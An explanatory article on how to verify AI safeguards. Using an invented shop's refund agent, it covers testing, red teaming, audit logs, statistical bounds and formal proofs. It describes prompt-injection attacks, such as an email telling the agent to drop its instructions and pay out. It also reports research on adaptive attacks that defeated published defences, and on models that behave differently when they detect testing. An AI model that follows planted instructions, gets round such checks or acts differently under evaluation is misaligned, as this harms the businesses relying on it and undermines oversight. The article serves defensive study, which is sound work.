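# Verifying that AI safeguards work: testing, penetration tests and audit logs

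## What it means to verify a safeguard

A safeguard, or mitigation, is any measure meant to make a bad outcome from an AI system less likely or less harmful. Developers, who build AI models, train them to refuse certain requests. Deployers, who put the models into products, add filters, limit what the system can access, or run it in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where mistakes do little damage. Verifying a safeguard means gathering evidence that it does what its owner claims. Most people who rely on such a claim, including customers and regulators, never see the checking, so they need assurance, which is justified confidence that the claim holds.

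Take an invented shop with a customer-service agent. An agent is software in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT, decides on the next step and calls tools to carry it out. This one reads customers' email, looks up orders and issues refunds. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* has a similar case, in which a customer tells the system to drop its earlier instructions and pay him $1,000, and the message must get past several layers of checks before any refund function runs. The shop has five safeguards:

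- refusal training, by which the developer taught the model to turn down requests that break its rules
- a filter on inputs and outputs, usually a smaller model plus some fixed rules, which blocks messages that look like attacks and replies that leak private data
- a refund limit in code: the payment software rejects anything above $200, whatever the model asks for
- human approval for refunds above $50 (in the set-up that OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes, the model can still propose the action, but the run pauses until a person approves or rejects it)
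- an alert system that notifies staff of odd patterns, such as a burst of refunds to one account

### From a slogan to a testable claim

Suppose the shop announces that its agent "is protected against prompt injection". A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads, which the system then follows as if they came from its user. Here the material is a customer's email. (Some authors also count a customer's own manipulative chat message, as "direct" prompt injection. The more usual word for an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should stop is jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests.)

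The announcement is probably false if taken literally. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers slip commands into a database query. Programmers can prevent SQL injection because a database can keep commands and data apart. An LLM does not separate them; it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore thinks prompt injection may never go away entirely, and he tells buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" it.

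A claim that someone could check would look more like this:

> From 1 March to 31 May, at most 1 of 200 attack campaigns against version 4.2 of the refund agent results in a refund that breaks the shop's rules. In each campaign, a customer who knows what kind of filter the shop uses hides instructions in up to ten emails.

The sentence is clumsy, but every part of it has a purpose. It names the threat, a wrongful refund, so it leaves open whether the same emails could extract another customer's address. In its guide *AI security testing*, OWASP AI Exchange, an open community of security practitioners, asks testers to list the kinds of threat they did not test and to treat those gaps as findings.

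The attacker's resources matter just as much. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) puts the success rate of prompt injection at about half when attackers get ten tries, based on developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025. If the tries were independent, that would correspond to roughly 7% per try. A vendor could then advertise that the defence "blocks 93% of attacks", even though an attacker with ten tries would get through about half the time. The attacker's knowledge matters too. An adaptive attack, designed for the particular safeguard, is a harder test than a list of known attacks.

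OWASP AI Exchange recommends running each attack several times and reporting the failure rate, since an LLM may resist an email on one run and obey it on the next. The rate the shop can accept depends on how much harm a failure would do, and David C says an LLM may be the wrong tool for some uses. The claim above is also incomplete, because a filter that blocked every email would satisfy it. The shop therefore needs to measure both false negatives (harmful emails that the filter misses) and false positives (harmless emails that it blocks or flags).

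The version and the dates identify which system the evidence describes, and when. OWASP AI Exchange recommends that testers use the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production. The payment-card industry has a comparable rule for ordinary computer systems. Its security standard requires authorised attacks on a regular schedule and after system changes, according to LIMSWiki's *Penetration test*. If the shop switches to a new model on 15 April, its March results no longer describe the agent that handles the email.

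### Five ways of getting evidence

| Method | What it is | What the shop could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Running the system on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what should happen | How often does the agent overpay on these 500 emails? |
| Red teaming | People or programs try to make a system or its safeguards fail, in order to find weaknesses | Which ways of cheating the agent had nobody thought of? |
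| Penetration test | An authorised attack on a defined set of computer systems within a fixed time, ending in a report of weaknesses | How far could an intruder get into the email, order and payment systems? |
| Audit log | A time-ordered record of what a system and its users did, which others can check later | What led to this refund on 9 April? |
| Audit | An examination of evidence against stated criteria, preferably by an outsider | Does the evidence bear out what the shop tells its bank? |

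The boundaries are loose, and people in the field use "red teaming" for nearly everything in the first three rows. The difference between testing and red teaming is still worth keeping. A red team that gets one wrongful refund has proved that it can be done, but the number of times the team succeeds is a poor guide to how often real customers will, because the team chose its own attacks.

Constraints on the attackers also affect what a penetration test can find. The entry *penetration testing* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes assessors who try to get around a system's security features, typically "under specific constraints". The ATIS telecommunications glossary's entry, also titled *penetration testing*, keeps an older definition from the US Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers. Under that definition, the attackers may use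 all the design documents, including source code and circuit diagrams, and face only the restrictions that apply to ordinary users, so a test that finds no flaws is stronger evidence that the system is secure.

NIST defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities. An *audit trail* must also contain enough to reconstruct a sequence of events from its beginning to its result. The shop's payment ledger is only an audit log. It lists the refund of 9 April but not the email that prompted it or the model's request to the payment tool, so nobody could tell from it whether an attack took place. David C suggests logging the model's full input and output and all its tool calls, including failed ones, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to get the wording right. For agents, such a record is called a transcript and covers the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs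 of one run. A log is tamper-evident if a later change or deletion leaves a detectable trace, even if nothing prevents the change.

Some organisations assemble all this evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Most of these methods are much older than LLMs. ATIS's *audit trail* defines the term both in accounting, as the records of accounting operations on which an audit rests, and in computer security. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red teaming to Prussian war games of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy, and through American Cold War simulations. By its account, the practice reached computers in the 1980s, when the National Security Agency had independent evaluators play the attacker against classified systems. The term became widely known in AI in August 2023, when thousands of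 people signed up at the hacker conference DEF CON to try to make eight language models misbehave, almost entirely by typing messages to them. *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some experts consider this closer to stress testing than to the break-ins of a traditional cyber red team.

### Would it work, and did it?

Design effectiveness is whether a safeguard would work if people ran it as intended. Operating effectiveness is whether it did work over a stated period of use. Auditors of American listed companies test the two separately under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees them. The distinction also applies fairly well to the refund agent.

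Human approval can have a sound design and still fail in operation. An employee with enough time to read the email and the order history will catch most wrongful refunds, but if the log shows that she approved 200 refunds in ten minutes one Monday, she could not have read them properly. The refund limit has a design flaw, even if it always operates as written, when the code rejects every refund above $200 but lets the agent issue four refunds of $190 on the same order.

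PCAOB also ranks the kinds of evidence. The weakest is asking the support manager whether staff review refunds, which PCAOB does not accept on its own. Watching a reviewer at work is stronger, and inspecting the approval records is stronger still. The strongest is re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control herself, for example by judging a sample of past refunds afresh or by submitting one for $250 to see whether the code rejects it. Tests provide more evidence when they cover a longer period or are done closer to the date of the claim. The standard sensibly requires less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works, though an occasional lapse does not by itself mean that a control is ineffective.

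PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided the company manages its computers well. That expectation fits the refund limit, but it does not obviously fit an LLM-based filter. Such a filter is automatic, but it can treat the same email differently on two runs, and people keep rewording their attacks on it. With refusal training, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently (evaluation awareness), so good results before launch may not carry over to real use.

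### The model and the system around it

Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, ran a benchmark that seems well suited to the shop. It has 100 attack scripts in ten areas of customer service, each an attempt to talk an agent into an unearned concession. Zhang sent the scripts to five models, and two LLM judges scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 4 or more counting as a successful attack. Airline support was the easiest area to exploit.

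But Zhang gave the models no tools, browsing or documents, so they could not move money, and scored only the first reply. This was a deliberate choice, with the advantage that all five models face identical conditions. The benchmark therefore tests refusal training and hardly tests the shop's other four safeguards. Even with a poor score, the shop may lose little money if the refund limit holds. A good score is not very reassuring, because attackers can write to the shop by email and keep writing, and OWASP AI Exchange warns that resistance to a single message does not predict resistance over a long exchange.

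Testing the system means sending the attack along the route a real one would take, through the mail server and the filter to the model and then to the payment software. OWASP AI Exchange recommends this, along with a second test that bypasses the model, in which testers send forged refund requests straight to the software that checks them. The second test is useful because if the model refuses every malicious email in the first, the refund limit is never triggered, and testers can't tell whether it works. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives a corresponding design rule that access checks and approval steps must hold even if the model follows instructions planted in what it reads.

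Majumdar and colleagues think that AI red teaming has focused far too much on models. They want it to also cover a system's whole life, starting with whether the task needs AI at all. But the results of system tests are specific to one deployment, so another shop with the same model and a different payment system would learn little from them.

### A safeguard on paper

A policy, a setting or a certificate of a completed exercise shows that somebody worked on a safeguard, but not that the safeguard would block a wrongful refund. *AI-GRACE* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, separates the policy that restricts access to some data from the control that enforces the restriction when the agent requests the data. Deployers of LLMs can easily confuse the two, because they can type "never refund more than $200" into the model's instructions and assume that the limit will be enforced.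 *AgentStripes* (2026), a scheme for grading agents, gives credit for runtime rules only where mechanisms enforce them, not where they merely appear in prompts that the agent may ignore.

A project can also have real controls in the wrong place. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026), a survey of AI agent projects, found that broad controls often coexist with a gap at the action that needs protecting. In one project, the study found no limit on which web addresses the agent's browser could open, and the browser could return secrets it came across. The project could still have passed a review that checked only whether safeguards existed.

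CSET points out that organisations mean such different things by red teaming that the label alone does not make a model safe or secure. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) adds that red teaming is episodic and covers only the attackers its planners imagined, and argues for continuous monitoring after launch. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 AI developers with published safety frameworks by late 2025. These frameworks show which tests and measures the developers intend to carry out. Bengio and colleagues also report important gaps in the evidence on whether technical safeguards work in the real world.

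A document would be more useful if it listed what a tester should try. *AI-GRACE* calls for a record of each control's condition, location, owner, evidence produced and behaviour on failure. The last item is easy to overlook. If the shop's approval service crashes, refunds may either be held or all go through without approval. An engineer can find out which by switching the service off in a test copy.

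## How much a passed test can prove

Suppose the shop runs 300 attack campaigns against its refund agent and none of them gets any money. An agent that pays out in one of every 1,000 campaigns would pass the same test about three times out of four, so a clean result does not show that the failure rate is zero. It does make high failure rates implausible, and a short calculation shows how high the rate could still plausibly be.

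### The bound from a clean run

Let p be the chance that a single campaign succeeds. Assume that p is the same for every campaign and that the campaigns are independent. The safeguards then stop any one campaign with probability 1 − p, and stop all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. At the usual 95% confidence level, testers rule out every value of p for which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary is where (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

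p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or about 3/n once n is above 30 or so, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

With 300 clean campaigns, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean campaigns. To support its claim of at most 1 success in 200 campaigns, the shop needs about 600 clean campaigns. If one of those 600 succeeds, the bound rises to about 0.8%, and the shop would need roughly 950 campaigns with no more than one success to support its claim.

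An agent patched after a failure is a different system, so the other 599 campaigns can't be counted as clean tests of it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one, and that running the repaired software for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident in the fix.

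The 95% means that testers who follow the procedure will wrongly clear a system worse than the bound at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being below the bound. To get that probability, testers would have to combine the result with what they believed about the agent before the test.

### Very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini did that calculation for software whose failures could kill people. One requirement they considered was the civil airliner limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flying hours. They assumed the best possible test result, t₀ hours without a failure, and an observer who starts with a kind of complete ignorance about the failure rate. For that observer, the chance that the software runs another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another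 1,000 is 50%. A 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing first, or about 114,000 years.

An observer who starts with more confidence in the software needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that confidence rather than on the test. Someone who wants to conclude, after a test of only a thousand hours, that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure must have more or less believed that before the test began.

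In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA made the point in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy can expect to wait over a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they can expect to wait 114 years.

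Finding and fixing bugs during testing improves a program less and less as testing goes on. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose 3.6-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. The bugs that cause failures most often show up first, so each later fix removes a rarer one and helps less. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

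A good track record doesn't prove what testing leaves unproven either. Suppose a vendor has used the same development method for ten products, and all ten met their target. If nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next product will also meet its target at (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes, which here is 11/12.

In one respect, this applies less to a refund agent than to an autopilot. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run fast. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing shrink to about 16 months. The shop's agent can answer test emails around the clock on many machines, so running 3 million campaigns would be expensive but feasible.

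The harder part may be deciding whether each result was a failure, and Butler and Finelli also mention the effort this takes. A program can check a refund against the shop's rules, but judging automatically whether a chatbot's answer gave someone dangerous help is much harder. If the grader misses half of all failures, n tests with no recorded failures support an upper bound of only 6/n on the failure rate, rather than 3/n.

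The 1993 argument has influenced safety standards. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software with the most demanding safety role, but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini describe how Britain's nuclear industry dealt with this problem. Its guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that about 30,000 clean trials would support. Engineers who needed a lower risk had to add separate safety mechanisms. The shop can follow the same policy by keeping its refund limit low enough that it loses little money if the agent is fooled.

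### Repeated attempts and chosen inputs

A failure rate per attempt means little without the expected number of attempts. If an attack has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 0.1% of the time therefore has about a 63% chance of working at least once in 1,000 attempts.

This makes the 300 clean campaigns less reassuring. They are compatible with a failure rate of almost 1%, and at that rate an attacker who also runs 300 campaigns has about a 95% chance of at least one success. To keep the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the shop would need a failure rate of about one in 100,000 per attempt, and about 300,000 clean trials to show it.

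Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose one wording in 1,000 fools the agent every time and the others never do. An attacker who picks one wording at random and sends it 1,000 times has a 0.1% chance of success, while one who tries 1,000 different wordings again has a 63% chance. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably do better.

He also breaks the 3/n bound itself, which holds only if the test inputs and the later inputs are random draws from the same pool. Imagine that an odd turn of phrase always gets past the shop's filter and occurs in one customer email in 100,000. A test on 300 randomly chosen emails will almost certainly come out clean, and the bound it gives is correct for ordinary customers. For an attacker who knows the phrase, the failure rate is 100%. More random emails would barely help, so testers need adaptive attacks. (Evaluation awareness undermines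 the bound in a similar way.)

The pool can change without any attacker. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested 174 fixed rules meant to block dangerous actions by AI agents. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two collections that their developers had put together, but 53% in a third, which covered cloud computing and similar systems that the rules did not target.

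### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

Developers can test thousands of requests before a launch, but a popular model then gets billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to address this gap by getting more information from each test. An ordinary test records only whether the model's answer was harmful. The researchers instead measured the probability that a given query produces a harmful answer, which can be well above zero even when every answer so far was a refusal.

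Most of the risk comes from the few worst queries. The researchers convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and rank the queries by score. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events like record floods, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. So they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it. From 900 test queries, for example, they can estimate the score that only one query in 90,000 should exceed, and convert it back to a probability.

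To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from a small part of them and compared the forecasts with the rest. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their estimate of the worst query's probability was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the settings they tried, some with as few as 100 test queries, the share was 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

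The forecasts can be far off, though. The average error across those settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities (the average absolute error was below 0.02), but tiny probabilities matter when a model answers a billion requests.

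Most of the experiments also used the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword as a stand-in for harm. A smaller experiment with sampled answers from one model gave good forecasts too. A separate experiment tested power-seeking and similar choices with multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that a model's answers to these may not match its behavior in open-ended use.

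Jones and colleagues forecast rates well below what the 3/n bound would support from 900 pass-or-fail results. To do so, they assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, that attackers don't adapt, and that the straight line continues beyond the data. They checked the line over at most three orders of magnitude and think it could extend to billions of queries. Butler and Finelli would probably object, since they argued in 1993 that a reliability model that works at moderate failure rates may be wrong at very low ones, and that no feasible experiment can settle whether it is. The method still seems useful for a developer who wants an early warning, but a low forecast would be weak grounds for telling a regulator that a rare failure won't happen.

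### Stacked safeguards

If one filter misses 10% of attacks, a second filter that also misses 10% seems to bring the total down to 1%. That is right only if the two fail independently. If they miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing and the total stays at 10%. With independent or positively linked failures, the answer lies somewhere between those two figures. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two layers that see the same input:

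joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For two layers that each have a 10% miss rate, the joint miss rate is 1% plus 9% times ρ, so even a moderate correlation of 0.43 raises it to about 4.9%.

That value of ρ is the median Yang found between pairs of LLM judges, models that read an agent's proposed action and decide whether to block it. Yang ran four judges and the set of fixed rules on 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which deserved blocking. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would together have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. The fixed rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, close to the predicted 1.4%. Judges from different companies were hardly more independent than judges from the same company.

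So a second safeguard of a different kind looks more valuable than a second opinion from another model. Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent, because there was too little data to establish it and no attacker was adapting to either. The rules also had an advantage in two of the three collections, because their developers had tuned or patched them on those same cases.

A layer's own score is also a poor measure of what it adds to the other layers. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed.

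Safeguards tend to fail together because some cases are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Strigini give this explanation for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. If one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. Butler and Finelli report the best-known experiment, in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than if the programs had failed independently.

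Testing can expose this kind of dependence but can hardly rule it out. Suppose two of the shop's safeguards each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same attack 0.01% of the time. After 300 tests without a joint miss, the shop can conclude only that the joint miss rate is below 1%, which it already knew from either safeguard alone. To show that the rate is no higher than 0.01%, it would need 30,000 tests without a joint miss.

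Alotaibi and Ahmed used an attacker who did adapt, and their results were less encouraging than Yang's. They put seven safeguards around a small open model and attacked each with 100 harmful requests. They could not show that any pair of safeguards had more diverse failures than the same attack run twice on a model with no safeguards. The strongest safeguard let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another, even though the second attacker had a thirtieth of the budget. Their main target was an old, weakly protected model, so the exact figures may not carry over to current ones. They also warn against combining results from separate attacks on each layer, because the message that beats one filter may be quite different from the one that beats the next. This is another reason to test the whole system.

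Layers are still useful. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defends them because no single technique is safe enough by itself, and a second layer helps whenever it catches anything that the first one misses. But a harmless request must also get past every layer. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, the full stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% that the layers' separate refusal rates had suggested.

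The shop's human approval step also makes test results harder to interpret. One of Yang's judges often answered "review", which passes the decision to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those cases count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed. The right figure depends on whether reviewers read the cases the judge sends them, and Yang had no data on human reviewers.

### Rare harms and false alarms

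Suppose 10 sessions in a million are harmful, and a detector catches 99% of them (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. In a million sessions, it will raise about 10 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If staff took three minutes to review each alarm, they would spend about 500 hours finding about 10 harmful sessions.

The sensitivity hardly matters here, because even 100% would leave the 10,000 false alarms in place. The false positive rate matters far more, as the table shows for the same million sessions.

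| Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

A vendor who tests a detector on 500 harmful and 500 harmless sessions won't see this problem, because nearly every alarm in that test is real. To show a false positive rate of at most 0.001%, the vendor would need about 300,000 harmless sessions without an alarm.

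A second detector run only on flagged sessions could cut the 10,000 false alarms to 100, if it also has a 1% false positive rate and its mistakes are independent of the first detector's. They may well not be independent, since a novelist asking about poisons could trigger both detectors. The share of harmful sessions is also usually a guess until someone samples live traffic.

### Where proof can replace testing

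Unlike the shop's other safeguards, the refund limit is a rule that a programmer can write down exactly. Suppose the payment software keeps a running total for each order and rejects any refund that would take the total above $200. The total starts at zero. If it is at most $200 before a request, it is still at most $200 afterwards, because the software either rejects the request or has checked the new total. By induction, the limit holds after any number of requests, regardless of what the model submits or who wrote the email, which no sample of tests could prove.

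*Tether* (2026) applies this idea to whole policies for agents. The user describes a starting state and a forbidden state, and the system searches for either a proof that no sequence of actions leads from the first to the second, or a sequence that does. An LLM drafts the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so Lean rejects a faulty draft.

A proof guarantees only the statement that was proved. The flawed refund code from earlier could be proved never to issue a single refund above $200, even though it let the agent issue four refunds of $190 on one order. Trying to prove that the total refunded on an order never exceeds $200 would turn up a counterexample after two refunds.

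Limits like these are useful because the tools that agents use often don't enforce any rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service benchmarks in which a tool carries out any correctly formatted command without raising an error, even if the written policy forbids it. *NOMOS* (2026) translates a written policy into rules, checks the rules before use, and then allows or blocks each tool call without consulting a language model. It bases these decisions on facts from tool results and users' messages, and ignores the model's own claims. *VeriGuard* (2025) proves that the code for a policy meets its stated conditions, and checks each of the agent's actions before the action runs.

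The weak point is translating ordinary language into formal rules. *Tether* concedes that writing a realistic policy is tedious and error-prone. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) has one LLM component write the rules and another criticise them, and reports covering much more of a written policy than earlier hand-coded rules did. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) objects that existing systems mostly leave this translation to an LLM whose output nobody validates, so the software may perfectly enforce the wrong rule. Littlewood and Strigini raised a related concern in 1993, that a proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones. If the support team has an old admin page that issues refunds without going through the checked code, the limit does not hold even though the proof is still valid.

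In all of these systems, the proof covers what surrounds the language model but not the model itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that provable enforcement needs a policy in a formal language with precise meaning and, usually, a well-defined set of actions for it to cover. A payment call fits that description, but "Don't let a dishonest customer talk you into a refund" doesn't, because nobody has a formal definition of dishonesty that applies to every possible email. Even with such a definition, a proof would have to trace every email through billions of learned numbers that no programmer wrote to a specification. If a customer falsely claims that a $150 parcel never arrived and the agent accepts the claim, the refund is within the proven limit, and the shop can only find out how often that will happen through tests.

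## Controlled tests of safeguards

Suppose the shop sends its agent 400 attack emails and 12 of them, or 3%, get a wrongful refund. This figure describes the agent with all its safeguards running, so it doesn't show whether the filter did anything. The model might have refused the other 388 emails without it. To find out, the shop has to send the same emails again with the filter switched off.

### With and without the filter

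Before the test, the shop records the exact versions of the model, its instructions, the filter and the payment software, and changes none of them until the test is over. It also decides what counts as a failure, so nobody can adjust the definition after seeing the results. Then it sends 400 attack emails and 400 ordinary ones through a test copy of the system twice, once with the filter and once without. Whoever grades the outcomes shouldn't know which run they came from.

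The results might look like this, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Attack emails that get a wrongful refund | 80 of 400, 20% (16–24%) | 12 of 400, 3% (2–5%) |
| Ordinary emails that the agent wrongly turns away | 4 of 400, 1% (0.4–2.5%) | 20 of 400, 5% (3–8%) |
| Typical time to reply | 4 seconds | 5 seconds |

The filter cuts the attack success rate by 17 percentage points. Both runs used the same emails, so the difference can't come from one run having harder ones. The uncertainty depends on how many emails had different outcomes in the two runs. If 70 emails got a refund only without the filter and 2 got one only with it, by chance, the interval for the difference is about 13 to 21 points.

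The second row matters as much as the first. If one email in 1,000 is an attack, then for every 100,000 emails the filter prevents 17 wrongful refunds but turns away about 4,000 more ordinary customers. The shop might reasonably decide not to use it, or to pass the blocked emails to staff. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a similar trade-off in one of its own tests. On cybersecurity requests in its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often.

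### Comparing with a cheaper safeguard

An organisation that doesn't buy an expensive safeguard will usually install a cheaper one, so a test should include both. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes such a comparison. The paper reports that language models recognise over 98% of risky actions when someone describes the situation in general terms, but only about 78% when they read the record of an actual run. When the same models act as agents, they avoid the risky action only about 13% of the time, so asking a model whether something is dangerous is a poor test of what it will do.

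Their safeguard uses this gap. It first rewrites the situation in general terms, because models judge situations better when they are described that way. A second copy of the agent's model, the verifier, then reviews each proposed action and sends back criticism if the action looks risky. The researchers tested eight models in 328 situations, each taken from an earlier run in which an agent had done something risky. They cut each run off just before the risky step and let the model being tested continue. One LLM simulated the tools and another scored the result for safety from 0 to 3, with only a 3 counting as a pass.

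| Pass rate | Plain agent | Written safety instructions | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Mean of all eight models | 14.0% | 45.3% | 69.3% |

Tang and colleagues report a 55.3% reduction in risky actions, but that figure is the rise in the mean pass rate in percentage points. The failure rate fell from 86% to 31%, a reduction of about 64%. Compared with written instructions alone, the verifier raised the mean pass rate by 24 points (the 28.2% in their text doesn't match their table), and DeepSeek-R1's pass rate by only 9 points. Without the instructions-only results in the middle column, the verifier would seem to account for all 62 points of DeepSeek-R1's improvement, although instructions alone produced most of it.

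The researchers also scored helpfulness from 0 to 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 1.52 ± 0.12 with the instructions and 1.45 ± 0.12 with the verifier, so there is no clear loss, and GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.79 to 1.12. But all 328 situations were risky, so the study can't show how often the verifier would obstruct an ordinary task, and the plain agents' 14% is not an estimate of how they behave in normal use. The verifier and the grader are both LLMs looking for risky actions, so they may overlook the same ones.

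### Why scores on fixed attack sets age

The easiest source of attacks is a published collection such as HarmBench (2024), a well-known benchmark of harmful requests. According to Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, HarmBench grades whether an answer gives useful forbidden help, rather than only whether it contains words of refusal. A fixed set is inexpensive, lets testers compare two versions on identical cases, and can show that an old weakness has come back.

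Scores on a published set of attacks tend to improve over time, even if real attackers are doing as well as before. Developers can train on those attacks or similar ones, while attackers move on to new ones. Eventually the set stops distinguishing between models. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models score near the maximum, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports the company's tests of its current flagship model.

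How a test set is built can also favour one model. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set consists of prompts that attacker models generated to beat earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, those models were bound to do badly on it. Half the prompts come from an attacker model that OpenAI did not use to produce training data, which is a sensible check on whether Astra learned to resist only the attacks used in training. Elsewhere, OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built those tests in the same way, part of the gap reflects the choice of prompts.

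### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed that fixed tests can be misleading. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, adapting their methods to each one. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their developers' own evaluations. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, and none of the defences was robust.

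The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from 2% in its developers' test to 96%. For two defences that change how the prompt presents untrusted text, the rate rose from as low as 1% on a benchmark's fixed attacks to above 95%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the HarmBench requests. HarmBench's list of harmful requests was therefore still useful, but the known ways of making those requests were outdated. Of the four filters tested, three let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%.

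An automated attack on MELON, a defence that relies partly on keeping something secret, succeeded 76% of the time when the attack program had no information about the defence and 95% when it had full information. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, and compared people with an automated attack on a subset of cases. The program succeeded in 69% of those cases, and the people collectively succeeded in 100%.

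These percentages don't predict how often a shop's customers would get past a filter. Nasr and colleagues allowed themselves a lot of computing power, chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, and gave the attack program the filters' confidence scores. They say that they were not measuring how hard each defence is to break, and that filters can still stop unsophisticated attackers. The benchmarks also differed, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't show that it was the best of the 12.

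Still, the study is strong evidence against using a fixed test to support a claim about determined attackers. The shop can keep its 400 emails for checking each update, but it should also tell someone how the filter works and pay them to try to break it. If they fail, that shows only that this attacker couldn't break the filter with this budget.

### One attempt or many

Developers now often report how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once within a given number of attempts. The choice of that number can change the result enormously, as these figures for prompt injection show:

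| Model and test | 1 attempt | 10 or 15 attempts | 100 or 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% (10) | 63% (100) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | | 78.6% (200) |
| The same with safeguards | | | 57.1% (200) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% (15) | |
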